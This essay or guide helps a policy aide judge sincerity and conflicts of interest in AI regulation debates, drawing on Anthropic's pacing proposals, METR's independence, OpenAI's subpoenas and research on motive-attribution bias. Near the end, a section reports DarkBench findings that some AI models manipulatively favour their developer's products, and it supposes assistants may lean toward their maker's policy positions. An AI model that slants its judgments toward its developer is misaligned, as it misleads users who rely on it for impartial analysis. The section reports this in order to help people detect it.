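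An earlier paper, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025), looks for ways to permit cooperation on safety without abandoning competition. It discusses joint testing, shared information and pooled resources. Customers lose little when two companies test each other's models but more when the companies agree on how fast to improve them, so an exemption from competition law that covered such agreements would need a much better justification.

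### How independent is METR?

METR discloses that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges (2026) quotes the disclosure in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and argues that an accountant with ties this close would have to withdraw from an audit. Sacks was therefore largely right about staff.

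The claim about investors is less clear. KSL reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free use of their models, which it also uses for its own research. A Substack writer, Kevin Bass, alleges that Anthropic shares donated by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz help to fund METR through two philanthropic organisations. Protos repeated the allegation in *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* but said it had not checked the claim. The head of Coefficient Giving, one of the two organisations, replied that the shares did not go to Coefficient. An aide could ask METR for a list of its donors and the amounts they gave.

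A larger concern is who controls the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the details would risk "handing out a road map for others to go faster". A company would give this reason whether it was worried about danger or protecting its trade secrets.

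METR could tell readers about the redactions, whereas Epoch AI could not disclose OpenAI's funding when it announced FrontierMath. METR also publicly contradicted Anthropic about the pace of acceleration and the threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low. An evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic would have kept quiet about the threshold. However, a report that a company's research has doubled in speed also makes the company look good shortly before it sells shares, so METR's criticism is weaker evidence of independence than it first appears.

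Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that bank supervisors matter only because the government can impose serious penalties. METR can't fine Anthropic, and Anthropic can end METR's access. Zvi adds that the companies have so far given evaluators less access than they promised. By November, Amodei wanted the law to require embedded evaluators at every frontier company. That would answer part of Karpf's objection if the evaluators could also report violations to someone who could punish the companies.

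Paying evaluators could make the problem worse. The American Conservative says that Anthropic has hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. If that figure is right, Accenture has far more to lose by annoying Anthropic than METR does.

### Slowing down without permission

Sacks had proposed a test of the companies' warnings. If the companies did not slow down, the warnings were a bid for regulatory capture. A sincere company might fail this test for the reason Anthropic gave when it dropped its pledge to pause, but passing it should still count as some evidence of sincerity. A few days later, TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* pointed out that no company had named a model it would delay.

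On 30 November Anthropic said it had postponed the start of pretraining, the first stage of building a model, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It also began a trial in which it waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one.

To use invented numbers, suppose an aide thinks it equally likely that Amodei's concern is sincere or feigned. She thinks a sincere company would have a 40 per cent chance of announcing a delay like this, and an insincere one a 20 per cent chance. The announcement then raises her confidence that he is sincere from 50 to 67 per cent. She has reason not to go higher, because Anthropic calls the measures experiments, its 14 days are far fewer than the 60 to 90 it wants in law, and outsiders can't tell whether it would have been ready to start in November.

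The delay did not obviously hurt Anthropic with investors either. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that its shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading that day. The rise could support the marketing charge, but investors may have been responding to Amodei's statement that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own, built faster with Claude's help. Shares in Salesforce and Adobe fell. The second essay also appeared after Anthropic had sold its shares, so it can't have been a ploy to sell them.

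Amodei made a larger concession in his principles for a law. He would let regulators stop a company from training a model or using it internally, as well as from releasing it. That power would threaten the core of Anthropic's business. His proposal will be stronger evidence of sincerity if the company still supports that power when Congress debates a bill, because an essay does not commit the company to anything.

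Sacks also made a concession in 2025, while arguing against Anthropic. He called superintelligence "beyond our control" and widespread job losses "legitimate things to worry about", although he saw no evidence for the level of alarm. He gained little by admitting this, so it deserves more weight than the same words from Amodei, but he admitted only that the dangers are worth worrying about.

### Supporters and critics with nothing to sell

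Some people proposed similar rules without owning a company that might benefit. On 5 August, more than five weeks before Amodei's essay, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published *How to pace the US frontier*, which outlines several tentative schemes for slowing the most capable models. They work at the AI Futures Project, a research group that sells no models. But they have reputations to protect as forecasters of rapid AI progress, and they were responding to an open letter signed by more than 1,000 employees of frontier companies, many of whom presumably own shares in those companies. Their support for such rules is therefore not fully independent of the industry's, but it is hard to explain as a sales pitch.

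Other critics accept that the danger is real but object to the companies' role in managing it. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse. But he thinks Amodei's moral concerns and financial interests can't be aligned, and notes that Amodei was not concerned enough to delay Anthropic's share sale. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) would give the decision to a citizens' assembly independent of the companies and national governments. Neither critic's position would help Anthropic get a favorable regulator, if that was the essay's purpose.

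Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, thinks the companies' concerns are both sincere and commercially convenient. That view fits the evidence better than either explanation alone. Anthropic understated its acceleration and delayed a model, which it would be unlikely to do if its warnings were only advertising. It also drafted a bill that would have removed inconvenient state laws, as a company protecting its interests would.

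### Has anyone shown capture?

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss set a demanding standard for claims of capture in their 2014 book, *Preventing Regulatory Capture*. The accuser must give an account of the public interest that others can challenge, show that policy shifted away from it and towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry intended the shift and acted in ways that could plausibly have caused it.

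The first part is possible but mostly missing from this dispute. An accuser could say, for example, that the public wants fewer incidents like the one at Hugging Face, with the least possible loss of competition and useful products. Sacks seems to care most about rapid progress and staying ahead of China, but he never explained how much risk he would accept for them. Without that explanation, nobody can say whether a slower pace would harm the public.

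The second part is not met. Congress has passed no law based on Amodei's proposals, so policy has not moved. The nearest thing to evidence is Anthropic's leaked draft. If Congress had passed it and people had ended up with less protection than state laws gave them, policy would have shifted towards the industry. But that would have been capture through weak rules, the opposite of what Sacks alleges.

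Half of the third part is easy to show, because Anthropic has published essays, drafted a bill and paid for political campaigns to change policy. Nobody has produced evidence that it intended to benefit at the public's expense. Its support for exempting small companies is evidence that it doesn't intend to crush them, but weaker evidence about its intentions toward Meta, which is large enough to be covered.

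Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what pacing would mean, which lets opponents accuse supporters of wanting things they don't want. A bill would settle much of the argument. An aide should look for these provisions:

- **Coverage.** The bill should define "near the frontier" by something measurable. A definition that brings in each challenger just as it threatens the leaders would support the capture charge, unless its model is also dangerous.
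- **Open weights.** It should say whether a developer that publishes a model is responsible for what others build with it during the waiting period.
- **Approval.** It should set deadlines for regulators and say what happens if they miss them. If a model must wait indefinitely, the companies whose models are already on sale benefit.
- **Antitrust.** Any exemption should cover named safety measures, exclude agreements on prices and customers, require a government official to be present, and expire unless Congress renews it.
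- **Evaluators.** Someone other than the developer should choose them, pay them and decide what they may publish.
- **Liability and state law.** The bill should state that compliance is no defence in court and that states may go further.

Amodei's November essay would meet the last of these tests. According to Zvi, Anthropic's leaked draft would have failed the part of that test about state law, so the aide should ask the company's lobbyists which of the two they now want Congress to pass.

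## How the person judging goes wrong

An aide who judges other people's motives has motives of her own, though after weeks of studying theirs she may start to feel that she alone is neutral. Psychologists have also found several ways in which people misjudge the motives of others.

### Seeing bias in other people

Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002), in *The Bias Blind Spot*, asked people how prone they and the average American were to eight biases, including following one's self-interest and disliking a proposal because an opponent made it. Participants rated themselves as less biased. In 2021 other researchers repeated the study with 924 Americans and 45 students in Hong Kong, and found a large gap of about one standard deviation. Some individuals may have been right about themselves, but people can't on average be less biased than the average person.

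The usual explanation is that people look inside themselves for bias and don't find any, because it mostly works without their noticing. They do notice when they put off work, and the gap for ordinary failings such as procrastination was only about a third as large.

Telling people about the problem does little to correct it. In one of the 2021 samples, 621 Americans compared their own character with the average American's and then read that most people flatter themselves in such comparisons. 82 per cent still said their answers had been accurate or too modest.

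People also overestimate how far self-interest determines what others think. Dale Miller and Rebecca Ratner reported this in 1998, and *Self-interest Is Overestimated* (Lyu, Ho and colleagues, 2021) replicated two of their studies with 800 people in the United States and 799 in Britain. Participants overestimated how much a payment would affect other people's willingness to give blood. They overestimated the effect of smoking on people's views of smoking policy even more, by 0.75 standard deviations in one country and 0.84 in the other.

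The smoking study is closer to AI policy. If an aide infers an engineer's views on audits from the engineer's employer, the guess will probably be too extreme. But smokers, unlike lobbyists, aren't paid to argue for a position, so the finding applies better to employees, researchers and voters than to a company's official testimony.

### Love for us, hatred from them

*Motive attribution asymmetry for love vs. hate drives intractable conflict* (Waytz, Young and Ginges, 2014) surveyed 285 American Democrats and Republicans, 497 Israelis and 1,266 Palestinians about why each side in a conflict fights. Higher numbers in the table mean a stronger motive, but they are comparable only within one survey.

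| Who rated whom | Love for their own side | Hatred of the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Americans on their own party | 4.47 | 3.63 |
| Americans on the other party | 3.53 | 4.56 |
| Israelis on Israelis | 3.10 | 2.30 |
| Israelis on Palestinians | 2.23 | 3.27 |
| Palestinians on Palestinians | 3.34 | 3.29 |
| Palestinians on Israelis | 2.77 | 3.45 |

Waytz and colleagues call this pattern a bias, by which they mean only a tendency, and they didn't independently measure anyone's real motives. Still, the two sides' accounts contradict each other, so at least one must be wrong.

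In another of their experiments, with 331 Americans, some participants were offered money for judging the other party's motives accurately. Participants without this offer rated hatred as a motive of the other party at 5.27 and love at 3.89. With the offer, the ratings were 4.35 and 4.70. By contrast, larger prizes did not shrink the gap in factual beliefs between the debaters who had persuaded themselves of their assigned side. People may call their opponents hateful partly because they lose no money by doing so. However, nobody can look up a party's true motives, so some participants may have guessed that the researchers would judge accuracy by what the other party says about itself.

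*The influence of perceived threat on the motive attribution asymmetry bias* (Hughes and Stewart, 2025) reports the same pattern in two studies, of 635 and 641 Americans, neither of them preregistered. People who felt more threatened by the other party thought worse of its motives but no better of their own party's. Many people on both sides of the AI debate feel threatened, some by the technology and some by laws that could ruin their companies. The two sides may be less hostile to each other than political parties are, so the effect could be weaker.

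### Reviewers with interests of their own

American funding rules leave universities to review their own researchers' financial conflicts of interest. Bruton and Sacco (2017), in *What's it to me?*, simulated this arrangement with 229 students. They told the students, falsely, that research money won by their own university would increase their tuition rebates and that money won by its rivals would reduce them. The students then judged ten cases in which a researcher had a financial conflict.

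The students let both the research and the outside funding continue in 44 per cent of cases when the researcher worked at their own university, and in 36 per cent when the researcher worked at a rival university. Yet both groups of students rated the conflicts as about equally serious, unethical and likely to affect the researcher's objectivity.

The effect is modest, and participants' loyalty to their university may explain some of it, because the experiment varied loyalty and money together. But an aide whose senator sponsors the bill could easily make the same mistake by carefully writing down a friendly witness's stake and then ignoring it.

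### Common mistakes

An aide who supports an audit bill might spend an afternoon tracing the donors of a think tank that opposes it and never look up the safety group that helped draft the bill. After a month of this, her files would list only opponents' interests, and she would sincerely report that the opponents are the ones with conflicts.

People who find an interest behind an argument may also be tempted to dismiss it without checking whether it is right, which is Bulverism. They may judge a selfish act more harshly when it also does some good. In *The tainted altruism effect*, Alcala, Johnson and colleagues (2022) asked 501 Americans about a shop owner who spent millions on publicity. Participants rated him 5.28 out of 9 if they read that he had donated the money to a children's hospital to attract customers, and 6.76 if they read that he had bought advertising, which helped no sick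 children. The order reversed when participants were reminded that he could have spent the money the other way.

A developer that supports a useful safety law because it will hurt a rival could be judged the same way, and look worse than a developer that openly lobbies to cut its own costs. The reminder in the experiment suggests that people can correct for this by asking what the developer would otherwise have done and whether the public would have been better off.

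People can also be too quick to call a change of view opportunism. Suppose a researcher used to defend open-weight models and now wants to restrict them. Since then, she has joined a company that sells closed models, and AI agents have attacked Hugging Face. To judge which event changed her mind, an aide could look at other researchers who held her old view and did not change jobs. If six out of ten of them also changed their minds, the attack is a good enough explanation, but if none did, her new job looks more important.

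People whose interests are merely harder to see get too much trust. Nvidia publishes its revenue, but a professor need not publish the fact that his reputation depends on an old forecast. Earlier, an expert with no stake raised the aide's belief that a bill would drive out start-ups from 30 to 75 per cent. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that he has a hidden stake and would then testify just as the investor did:

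- chance that he makes the claim if it is true: 0.7 × 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.775
- chance that he makes it if it is false: 0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.80 = 0.31
- likelihood ratio: 0.775 ÷ 0.31 = 2.5

Her belief should then rise only to 52 per cent, so a few questions about his funding and past positions could matter more than anything else she asks him.

### Should people presume good faith?

The Ethics Centre's *We shouldn't assume bad intent from those we disagree with* uses the findings of Waytz and colleagues to argue that we should presume good faith. It is hard to listen to people while believing that hatred drives them. Too much distrust is also harder to notice than too much trust. If an aide believes a dishonest lobbyist, she may eventually find out that he misled her, but if she refuses to meet an honest one, she may never learn what he would have told her.

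In *Assume Bad Faith*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, Zack Davis argues against presuming good faith. He thinks people's apparent reasons differ from their real ones so often that it makes little sense to treat hidden motives as a rare offence that should end a conversation. He would answer the argument whatever the motive. He counts people who have fooled themselves as acting in bad faith, so the charge is much milder than an accusation of lying.

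An aide does the same work under either attitude when she can check the claim. Davis's advice is also easier to follow, because the aide doesn't have to persuade herself that everybody is honest. But following it takes time, and someone who doesn't care whether his objections are true can invent them faster than she can answer them. When she has to take someone's word or decide whether to offer a concession, she needs an estimate of that person's sincerity, which neither default attitude gives her.

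Scott Alexander drew a related contrast in *Conflict vs. Mistake* (2018). "Mistake theorists" compare politics to doctors disagreeing over a diagnosis, so better evidence and debate should help. "Conflict theorists" see it as a struggle between groups that want different things, so what matters is who has power. *Conflict vs. mistake in non-zero-sum games*, a reply posted on LessWrong in 2020, suggests that people may resemble one type or the other more because of their negotiating position than their worldview. For example, a company that likes the current rules might well prefer to call its critics mistaken.

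Disputes in AI policy can be about facts or about competing interests. Nvidia and a senator may disagree about whether export controls speed up Chinese chipmaking, and evidence could bring them closer. A developer and a hospital harmed by its model may agree on every fact and still fight over who pays.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

An accusation about motives can also be a tactic. From August 2025 OpenAI sent subpoenas (legal demands for evidence) to non-profits that had criticised its plan to restructure as a for-profit company. Elon Musk was suing to stop the plan, and OpenAI suspected that he or other rivals were behind its critics. At least seven groups had reported receiving subpoenas by 20 October, according to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025).

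OpenAI asked the Midas Project, a watchdog with one employee, to name all its funders and say when and how much each had given. It also wanted the group's documents and communications about OpenAI's governance. Its demands to Encode, which had three full-time employees and had worked on SB 53, included documents about that bill. It reportedly asked another group about SB 1047.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, gave the company's reasons for subpoenaing Encode in a post quoted in Goldman (2025), *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*. He said that Encode had supported Musk in the lawsuit and had not "fully disclosed" its funding, and that OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had a competing commercial interest. He called subpoenas a standard way to gather information. A lawyer for OpenAI said the aim was to expose conflicts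 of interest, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*.

Kwon was responding to Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, who had written on X that Musk did not fund Encode and that OpenAI was using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project said that if OpenAI had asked whether Musk funded him, he would have answered "man I wish". His group had taken in less than $75,000 the year before. The San Francisco Foundation, which also received a subpoena, said it had told OpenAI months earlier that it had no relationship with Musk.

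Encode refused to hand over any documents, and by 10 October it had heard nothing more. Johnston also did not hand over everything OpenAI wanted. In August a judge who had let OpenAI gather evidence on some related matters said the court was reconsidering after seeing how much the company wanted. The subpoenas still did some damage. Insurers refused to cover Johnston's group, at least one of them because of the dispute, and Encode avoided large legal bills only because its lawyers worked for free. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great". SB 53 became law anyway, and Musk's lawsuit continued. In January 2026 a judge ordered a jury trial (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*, 2026).

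It was fair for OpenAI to ask whether Musk was funding Encode. Legislators should know if a competitor secretly pays an advocacy group, and Encode had chosen to file a brief in the lawsuit. But OpenAI could have asked about Musk's money in one page. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that such broad demands might suit a fight between giant companies but were "really oppressive" for non-profits. The request about SB 53 is the hardest to defend, unless OpenAI thought Musk was behind that lobbying too.

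Calvin's accusation of intimidation is a claim about motive, and the subpoenas show what OpenAI asked for but not why. He waited to make the accusation until Governor Newsom had signed SB 53, because he didn't want a quarrel between Encode and OpenAI to distract people from the bill. That was sensible, because the text of SB 53 would have been the same even if Musk had paid for all of Encode's work.

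### Asking an AI assistant to judge

An aide who is short of time might ask an AI assistant whether a company's argument is sound. But the companies that make the leading assistants are parties to these disputes. An assistant's answers may be biased toward its developer's position even if nobody intended that, because the employees who choose the training examples may find the company's views reasonable.

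*DarkBench* (2025), by Esben Kran and colleagues, used 660 prompts to test models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Mistral for manipulative behaviour. Some prompts checked whether a model favoured its own developer's products, and the researchers concluded that some models did. Favouring a developer's chatbot is quite different from favouring its position on an audit bill, so this finding is only a reason to check whether models do the second.

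The aide can test whether the label matters by asking the assistant to score a proposal labelled as Anthropic's out of ten, then asking it to score the same proposal in a new conversation with OpenAI's name on it. She should repeat this several times, because answers vary. If the average is 8 with one name and 5 with the other, the label is affecting the score. If the averages match, the assistant may still favour its maker's position, since it may have learned the position without the name attached.

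Asking AI assistants from several companies helps, but all those companies might benefit from the same weak rule. The person judging is safer using an assistant for work she can check, such as finding the clause that exempts small developers, and then reading the clause herself.

### Safeguards

An aide who knows about these biases still needs practical ways to counter them, such as listing the weaknesses in their own case, as the students in the motorcycle lawsuit did.

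The person judging can imagine the same argument coming from the other side. If a safety group says without data that a bill would halve the risk of a catastrophe, she should ask how she would react to a trade association that said, also without data, that the bill would halve investment. If she would demand a study from either group, she should demand one from both.

She can also write down her verdict on a claim before looking up who made it. This is awkward in practice, because witnesses introduce themselves and she may already have listed everyone's interests. A colleague could give her a list of the factual claims in the written testimony with the names removed. She can mark the claims that depend on the speaker's word and consider the speaker afterwards. She can then see from her notes how much the name changed her mind.

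A Senate staffer assessing testimony on a bill should ask someone who wants the bill to fail to check her work, since the students in Bruton and Sacco's study described conflicts of interest fairly and still favoured their own university. If nobody like that is available, she can at least list her own interests alongside the witnesses', including her senator's position and any job she hopes to get next.

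Finally, she can record predictions. Suppose she thinks that 20 opponents of a bill have strategic objections, and predicts with 80 per cent confidence that each won't soften after the sponsor fixes the stated problem. If she is judging well, about 16 won't soften. If only ten don't, she has been too cynical. She should keep a separate tally for people on her own side, because she may be too cynical about opponents and too trusting of allies, and a combined score could hide both errors.
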